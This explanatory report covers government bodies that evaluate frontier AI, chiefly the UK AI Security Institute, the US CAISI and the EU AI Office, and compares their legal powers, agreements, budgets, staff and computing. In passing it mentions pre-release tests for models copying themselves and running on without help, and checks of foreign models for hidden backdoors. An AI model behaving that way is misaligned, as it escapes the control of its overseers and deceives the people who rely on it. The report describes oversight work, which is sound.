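# Government capacity to evaluate and secure advanced AI

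## What are government AI evaluation bodies, and why do they exist?

Government AI evaluation bodies are small public offices whose researchers and engineers test advanced AI models and tell the rest of the government what those models can do. The two best documented are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were founded in late 2023 and have since been renamed. AISI's stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce, and is the US government's main contact for companies whose commercial models it might test.

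Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) used the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The newest flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is an example until better models overtake it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the AI Security Institute measured the cyber skills of leading models, including two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that these two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how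 long it has to prepare, since a hacking skill found only in closed models today may be free to download in about half a year.

Designing a test takes judgement. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

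A standard is an agreed, written way of doing something, so that different laboratories' results are comparable. NIST took a step towards one with a publication on the statistics of language-model tests, in which it argues that evaluators should commit to an explicit statistical model when they analyse scores. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attacks that AI makes easier. It includes CAISI's checks of foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs.

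Car safety offers a useful comparison, which the Associated Press drew. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards, so that one agency both tests and makes the rules. With AI, governments have mostly split the work:

- An evaluator, such as AISI, measures and advises.
- A regulator makes or enforces rules that bind companies. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is the nearest example.
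- A standards agency, such as NIST, works out methods that companies mostly adopt by choice.
- An intelligence agency, such as the UK's GCHQ, gathers secret information about hostile states, terrorists and criminals, some of which bears on what they could do with an AI model.

These distinctions blur in practice. CAISI is an evaluator inside a standards agency, and its duties go well beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its newest name, lists help with voluntary standards and assessments of "adversary" systems and of the state of international competition. It also lists a duty that belongs to trade diplomacy, defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

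In Britain, the distinction between evaluator and regulator was clear at the start. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the UK institute was not a regulator and would not make policy. That distinction has become harder to maintain. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

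### Why governments want testers of their own

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister, gave the fullest early statement of the case for these bodies in a speech on 26 October 2023 (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of. He argued that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they were also competing to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

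The first of these claims was slightly too strong, because outside testers already existed. Seven weeks earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the UK institute's predecessor, had announced a partnership with the non-profit ARC Evals. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without help. But these testers worked at the developers' invitation, and AI companies can still limit what a private evaluator sees or disregard its findings, as the Associated Press noted of the firms that now vet OpenAI and Anthropic. A government body that depends on voluntary agreements has some of the same problem, which is a matter of its legal powers.

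Officials also knew far less about AI than the companies did. The Frontier AI Taskforce quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said of AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce set out to fix this. A minister without technical staff cannot check a developer's account of its own model, whether favourable or alarming, and so has little choice but to accept it.

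The strongest argument for government testers over private ones is that some evaluations require secret knowledge. If a model describes a step in making a nerve agent, it takes someone who knows the secret research to judge whether the description is correct and whether it reveals something the open literature leaves out. The same is true of cyber-attacks, where a state may know of software weaknesses that it has told no one about. However, being a government evaluator does not guarantee access to secrets. NIST gives CAISI the lead on *unclassified* evaluations only. Classified tests fall under a separate arrangement. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-written summary in a database of AI laws.

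There was also a political reason. Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", as a point of principle. The Center for AI Safety linked the new bodies to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. While a technology is young, governments can still shape it but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change. A testing body can help governments learn sooner, but it can also help them put off legislation, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

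Some observers doubt that the purpose of government testing is still clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in the Associated Press article what role it plays if officials also encourage the largest companies to set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. Its role is fairly clear for classified work, but otherwise depends on whether a government acts on what its testers find.

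### From taskforce to institutes

The UK acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, as Computer Weekly reported. The government modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Safety was only part of the original purpose, since the money was meant to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI", according to a later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect that its job was now to evaluate risk.

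Two months later the taskforce became permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told the House of Lords of the change in a letter of 2 November, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety, with a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances. The launch coincided with the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries by the institute's count, including China and the United States, agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Leaders and companies at the summit also agreed to collaborate on safety testing, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as Britain's contribution.

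The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit and placed it in NIST, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference work *US AI Safety Institute*. Singapore set up a national body at about the same time, and Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia followed over the next few years. Several of these bodies and the EU now belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

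The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would now support American innovation and examine foreign models closely. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the focus on security and said the challenge was to give the centre enough resources and authority.

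Judging by the public record, the work changed less than the language used to describe it. NIST lists a pre-deployment test (an evaluation before release) that the American and British institutes conducted together under their "safety" names, and the two bodies have also worked together under their later names. CAISI's official scope did narrow to "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. AISI still studies matters that "security" describes loosely at best, such as how AI models persuade people.

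In July 2026 a new British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI from the start. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The document also announced a new AI Taskforce for overall strategy, which is unrelated to the similarly named taskforce of 2023.

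The latest American change of name came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. They need not alter existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The official reason is that the old term no longer fits today's systems, though the newspaper attributes the change to the President's wish to improve the technology's poor public image.

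The order has little legal effect. It changes no statute and puts no duty on any private party, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It gave the President's science and technology assistant 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Until Congress does, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, which covers much simpler systems than frontier models. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine well beyond human ability, but the term "SI systems" in a US document does not imply that level of ability.

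NIST complied at once. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page with a new title, was last edited on 30 September. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier publications keep the old name. All its main duties from 2025 are still listed, including reviewing foreign systems and coordinating with defence and intelligence agencies. This report calls the centre CAISI throughout because most of its published work appeared under that name.

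### The seven parts of capacity

Whether any of these bodies can do its job depends on its capacity, which has seven parts:

1. Authority: the legal right to do the work, and above all to obtain a model or information from a company that would rather keep it.
2. Money: a budget large enough for the task and steady enough to plan by.
3. Staff: people who can design a test, run it and judge the result. The companies under test want to hire the same people.
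4. Computing power: the chips to run a model many times over, to train it further on chosen examples, or to study its inner workings.
5. Access to models: the chance to test a model before release, and in more depth than a customer could, for instance with its safeguards off.
6. Secure facilities: buildings and networks in which staff with security clearance can handle secret material and unreleased models.
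7. Influence: a route by which a finding reaches someone who can act on it, and who does.

A body can have plenty of some of these and almost none of another. In the summer of 2023, the UK's Taskforce had £100 million, a chair who reported to the Prime Minister, and a promise of "deep model access" from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But when Hogarth arrived in June, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in the department around it was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to take the job.

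Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its team had more than 50 years of collective experience, which it described, half seriously, as a tenfold increase in state capacity. Years of experience do not show whether a team can finish testing a model before its developer releases it. The AI Safety Institute did not report starting pre-deployment testing until its third progress report, after almost eight months of operation. Money and political backing came sooner than a team able to use them.

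Strengthening one part of a body's capacity can also weaken another. The move to the Cabinet Office brought AISI closer to the centre of government, and in September 2026 its new Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yet Hogarth, who now chairs AISI, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but only $10 million a year with which to use them.

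## What are these bodies legally allowed to do?

CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK may test any model that a developer agrees to show them or that anyone can download, but they cannot demand access to a model. The EU AI Office can, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The powers differ because CAISI's present mandate comes from a press statement and AISI began with a policy paper, while the EU AI Office gets its powers from a law.

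### CAISI: six tasks and no statute

CAISI's tasks appeared on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre is to:

1. write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
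3. assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread, and who is ahead internationally
4. look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
5. develop evaluation methods and run tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies
6. represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation and in the making of international standards.

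All six are things for CAISI to do, and none puts a duty on a company.

Congress has never passed a law creating CAISI. The centre's predecessor grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. CAISI outlasted the order and now depends on instructions from the Commerce Secretary and on the general powers of NIST. Congress told NIST to support voluntary AI standards when it passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that no statute contains the centre's long list of responsibilities. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

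Because the centre has no statute, an administration can change it just by asking. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November 2026, describes a recent request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. That description is too strong, since the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director and no law protects its independence.

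The White House had already given CAISI more tasks in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations involve CAISI. The plan recommends that CAISI study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". It also recommends that CAISI write guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations, convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and help gather and circulate intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

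The plan also gives CAISI a role in work that other agencies lead. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work with CAISI on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security would work with it on a centre for sharing warnings about AI security with operators of critical infrastructure. Intelligence officials would consult it on a standard for AI assurance, and federal security chiefs would do so when responding to incidents involving AI. These are a lot of tasks for a small office, and the plan does not rank them.

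The plan consists of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies and cannot require a company to hand over a model. CAISI cannot impose that requirement either, because it "is not empowered to publish regulations", according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe adds that CAISI's evaluations might still lead to regulation if they exposed risks that existing regulators could address. The plan encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

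### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

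Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their own agreements to fit the Action Plan, Tom's Hardware reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for:

- evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research
- testing in classified environments
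- participation by evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes
- exchange of information, which developers may use for "voluntary product improvements".

NIST adds that developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters a great deal for the quality of a test, because if a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model knew the answer. Somebody may later find a way around the safeguard. NIST does not say that developers always supply such versions, or who decides whether they do.

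The announcements also set no minimum time for a test, no rule for which models count as major, and no penalty for a developer that breaks its commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include all frontier companies. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer.

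In June the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, and that the administration was pressing the company by email to accept one. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to CNA's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it concluded in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

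Under a separate, voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may offer the government certain models up to 30 days before their trusted partners get them. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### AISI: a ministry's own laboratory

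The British government's 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. In February 2025, ministers changed the institute's name and adjusted its remit. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Neither the original remit nor the changes needed a vote in Parliament, because no Act of Parliament created the institute.

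Legally, AISI is just part of a government department, now the Cabinet Office. It cannot require a developer to supply a model, answer a question or postpone a release, so, like CAISI, it relies on developers' agreement. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's launch in June 2024. Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI in May 2026 alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

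AISI can, however, inform people who do have powers. According to Transformer, it has more influence in the British government than CAISI has in the US government, because it feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence depends on officials choosing to listen, which British law does not require.

### The EU AI Office: powers in law

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in January 2024. Its authority over developers comes from the AI Act, which gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that task to the Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test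 the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Commission can enforce these duties in four ways:

1. Information (Article 91). It may require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions by a deadline.
2. Evaluation (Article 92). The AI Office may test a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may demand access through an API (the interface through which software uses a model) or by other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint outside experts to do the testing.
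3. Measures (Article 93). It may require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It may also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Fines (Article 101). It may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing access to a model and supplying misleading information.

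Before formally requesting documents or access, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which a developer can explain its own tests and safeguards.

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Office relied on cooperation, mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The formal powers are too new to have a track record, so they can be judged only on the text of the law.

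The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, which is the stage where the American and British agreements are most useful. A developer must have its documents in order by the day of release, but it is doubtful whether the Commission has the right to examine a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

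### Four kinds of host

In January 2025 France announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA is a network of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together.

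| Body | Host | Legal basis | Power to compel access | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Standards agency (NIST) | Commerce Secretary's directions; no statute of its own | None | None |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Ministry (Cabinet Office) | Ministers' decision; no statute | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Regulator (European Commission) | AI Act | Yes, with fines for refusal | A list of systemic-risk models, but not test results |
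| INESIA (France) | Network of four existing bodies | Government decision; no new legal entity | None | None |

NIST, a standards agency, has worked on measurement for more than 120 years and cannot punish anyone, so a developer risks little by showing it a flaw. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers worry this aim could conflict with safety. CAISI's own tasks contain the same tension, since it tests American models for danger and also defends American technology against foreign rules.

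A ministry can act fastest. Britain had a working taskforce within months because ministers needed no legislation, and AISI's staff can brief them directly. But the institute's priorities and location change with the government, as they did in 2025 and 2026.

A regulator can act on what it finds, which neither of the other bodies can do alone. That power also makes developers more careful about what they volunteer, since anything they show the regulator may become evidence. An engineer who would freely discuss a half-understood fault with a researcher at AISI may want a lawyer present when talking to the Commission. Nobody knows how much candour is lost this way, which is one of the main uncertainties in the case for giving evaluators legal powers.

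INESIA, France's network, costs little to set up and draws on laboratories that already have staff and equipment. But its members keep their own budgets and priorities, so urgent work depends on each of them agreeing to put it first. France cannot give INESIA the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, because the AI Act reserves those to the Commission. At most, the Commission could appoint INESIA's specialists as outside experts.

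Most other governments have chosen a research body or a ministry:

- Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A 2025 law lets the government investigate AI problems and expects companies to cooperate, but sets no penalties.
- South Korea's institute belongs to ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, so the Korean body has the statutory footing that CAISI and AISI lack. The power to investigate companies belongs to the science ministry.
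- Canada's institute is in the innovation ministry and does much of its research through outside bodies. It is also called CAISI, which invites confusion with the American centre. A bill to regulate powerful AI systems lapsed in January 2025.
- Australia placed its institute in the industry department, where it advises regulators but does not regulate.
- Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.
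- India chose a hub with academic partners around it, under the electronics and IT ministry.

China separates the two functions more sharply. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and laboratories that represents the country abroad. The association has no power over companies, but the Cyberspace Administration of China does. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. These rules show that a government can make checks before release compulsory, but the checks deal largely with content, including political content, so they are poor evidence of whether China can measure dangerous capabilities.

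### Is voluntary access enough?

Voluntary agreements have given CAISI considerable access to developers' models. According to NIST, CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers had also let it test models with their safeguards off. No law in the countries discussed here has yet produced a comparable record of testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

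The British experience also suggests that legal power does not explain why some evaluators are stronger than others. Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI has no more legal right to access those models than CAISI, but it has far more staff and money. The comparison is imperfect, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Still, the companies gave AISI, a foreign body without legal powers, enough access to find serious faults, and then published what it found.

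Evaluators do not need permission to test an open-weight model once it is released. According to NIST, CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after its developer, Z.ai, released it in June 2026. Legal power matters most for closed models and for anything a developer has not yet released.

A developer can refuse a great deal here. It can decline to sign an agreement, as Meta had until at least June 2026. If it signs, it can still offer one model and withhold another, deliver a model too late for more than shallow tests, or leave the safeguards on. It can withhold its training data and internal test results. It can also release a model despite an alarming report, because companies have no legal duty to heed CAISI. The count of 40 evaluations does not show how often any of this happened, since it excludes the models CAISI never saw and does not indicate how many releases changed because of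 an evaluation.

The Congressional Research Service sees similar weaknesses in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Major developers might stay out, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review period might be too short to find the risks. Non-participation is the hardest of these to fix in a voluntary scheme, because the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to stay out.

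Officials can make it unattractive for companies to refuse. The administration pressed Meta, and in June 2026 the government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Companies that see this may decide that cooperating is safer, so the agreements may be less voluntary than they look. But this pressure comes from politicians and other offices, and CAISI cannot call on it. It also follows no published rule, so developers cannot know in advance how they will benefit from cooperating, and the public cannot check whether the government treats competitors equally.

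Unlike voluntary agreements, a legal power would cover unwilling developers and penalize false or incomplete answers. It would also put competitors on the same terms, so that a company would not lose time to a rival by submitting to a long test. In the United States, a developer without an agreement has no obligations to CAISI. In the EU, Meta refused to sign the code of practice but is still bound by the AI Act, and must show by other means that it complies.

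The Commission's right to demand source code is of little use unless someone can operate the model, design the right tests and recognise a bad result. Outside experts can fill part of a staff shortage, but they are scarce too. The right to documents is more useful to an understaffed office. A handful of specialists can read a developer's own test results and ask why an expected test is missing, and the threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to answer truthfully. But they would still be checking the company's account of its model rather than testing the model themselves.

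## How much money, staff and computing power do they have?

A government that wants to test AI models itself needs specialists to design the tests and computers to run them. CAISI has $10 million to $15 million a year for this, depending on what is counted, and probably a few dozen staff. AISI has about £60 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. Both are far smaller than the companies whose models they test.

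### Budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended in September, and the same sum in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation slightly reduced the value of that sum each year, while the centre took on the Action Plan's recommendations and testing agreements with three more companies. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The extra $5 million or so comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their computer systems.

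Congress appropriated $10 million, but CAISI has about $15 million to spend. The $10 million is the better guide to how many people the centre can employ, because a manager can't offer a permanent job on the basis of a two-year loan.

NIST also has AI funding beyond CAISI's budget. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) puts the agency's AI funding for fiscal 2026 at $55 million, with $10 million for CAISI and the rest for AI research. The article is a short item on a grants website, and it muddles the breakdown by crediting some of the research money to CAISI under its old name. CAISI's flat budget was not the worst possible outcome, since the article also reports that Congress rejected a 43% cut that the administration had proposed.

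The British figures come from a more official source, the research budgets published in October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until July 2026. AISI was allocated £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). The money is to "maintain current operations", according to a footnote. Ministers had therefore planned to cut AISI's budget by 9% and then hold it flat for three years, at a time when developers were releasing more models and more capable ones.

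Many accounts still use the older, higher figure of £66 million a year. The AI Security Institute's website gives it, and Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, lists it as the institute's annual budget alongside £240 million from the government, as if these were separate sums. The £240 million is four years of funding at £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of DSIT's settlement in June 2025.

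The standstill in AISI's funding may be over. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) listed the same sum after the Budget. Neither gives the number of years the money covers. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to about £100 million. Over a longer period, the annual rise would be smaller, but still large for a body that expected no increase.

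techUK is the trade association for Britain's technology industry, and it had asked for more AISI funding in its own submission to the Treasury. OpenAI has likewise urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. Companies have an interest in a competent tester, since its approval is worth more to them and a badly run test can delay a product. They may also prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator.

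Journalists disagree about how far AISI is ahead. Transformer says that it has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press story on ABC News says that CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. The two claims are consistent once one sees which figures go into each. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's budget is the following multiple of CAISI's:

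| | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI at £60 million ($80 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| AISI at £66 million ($89 million) | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Transformer's ratio matches a comparison of last year's British budget with an American budget that includes the loan, while the Associated Press ratio matches a comparison of the current British budget with the American appropriation alone. Eight is the fairer ratio for planned, recurring money in 2026.

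Figures from elsewhere are older and harder to compare. In 2025 the European Commission put the EU AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that total included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI in industry. Only one of the Office's units works on the safety of general-purpose models, which means far fewer than 125 people could test one. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or a little over US$7 million a year. Australia committed A$29.9 million to its own in late 2025. CAISI's budget is ordinary by these standards and AISI's is unusually large, but CAISI's looks small for a country that is home to most of the leading developers.

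The developers spend far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4, now long out of date, had cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than ten times CAISI's yearly appropriation. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. At that rate they would spend the equivalent of CAISI's yearly appropriation in about 42 minutes, and AISI's in less than six hours.

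Such comparisons exaggerate the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building it and serving it to millions of customers. But developers' wealth still hurts evaluators. It raises the salaries they must offer to hire skilled staff, and it determines how much computing power a model may have in real use, which evaluators may be unable to match in their tests.

### What $10 million buys

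Suppose, for illustration, that each technical employee costs CAISI $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space, equipment and a share of the lawyers and administrators. Then $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves $100,000, which buys very little computing. With the loan, CAISI has $15 million. It could keep the 33 people and spend $5 million on computing, or employ 50 people and have no money left to run tests.

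CAISI's real headcount is probably close to this. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to the department's last annual report (DSIT, 2026), and also employs people in policy, strategy and operations. If Transformer compared only technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30, and if it compared all staff, CAISI has rather more than 30 in total. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few dozen.

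Not all of these people test models, because CAISI has other work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists some of the projects CAISI took on in early 2026: an initiative on standards for AI agents, a project with the non-profit OpenMined on testing systems without exposing confidential data, and work on how to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. If half of an office of 33 did such work, about 16 people would remain to cover cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and Chinese models, and losing two specialists could leave nobody to cover one of those subjects.

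AISI's budget leaves room for mistakes. At the same assumed cost per person, 100 technical staff would take $30 million of its $80 million, leaving $50 million for other staff, computing and outside research. The institute's website says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants to other researchers. That total, which is not a yearly sum, is about twice CAISI's annual appropriation.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 models. These figures can't show that CAISI gets more from its money, because they count different things and don't measure how deep the testing went. Several evaluations can concern one model, and an evaluation may be a few days' work on a single skill or a long study by a large team.

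### Computing power

An evaluator's computing needs depend on the model and the kind of research. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers. The evaluator sends it questions over the internet, either free or for a fee. An open-weight model has to run on chips that the evaluator owns, borrows or rents. Most research that involves training a model further or examining its inner workings also requires such chips.

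Too little computing power makes tests misleading as well as slow. In July 2026 AISI warned that anyone interpreting a model's cyber risk should consider how much computing power went into the estimate, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that fails to break into a network on a small computing budget may succeed with many more attempts, so an evaluator with little computing power will tend to report that models are safer than they are.

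AISI is well placed for computing power. It says on its website that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing through two public programmes: the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for AI, and a programme for larger machines. The best known machine already running is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which the government launched in July 2025. Civil Service World reported that ministers have promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says they have also promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

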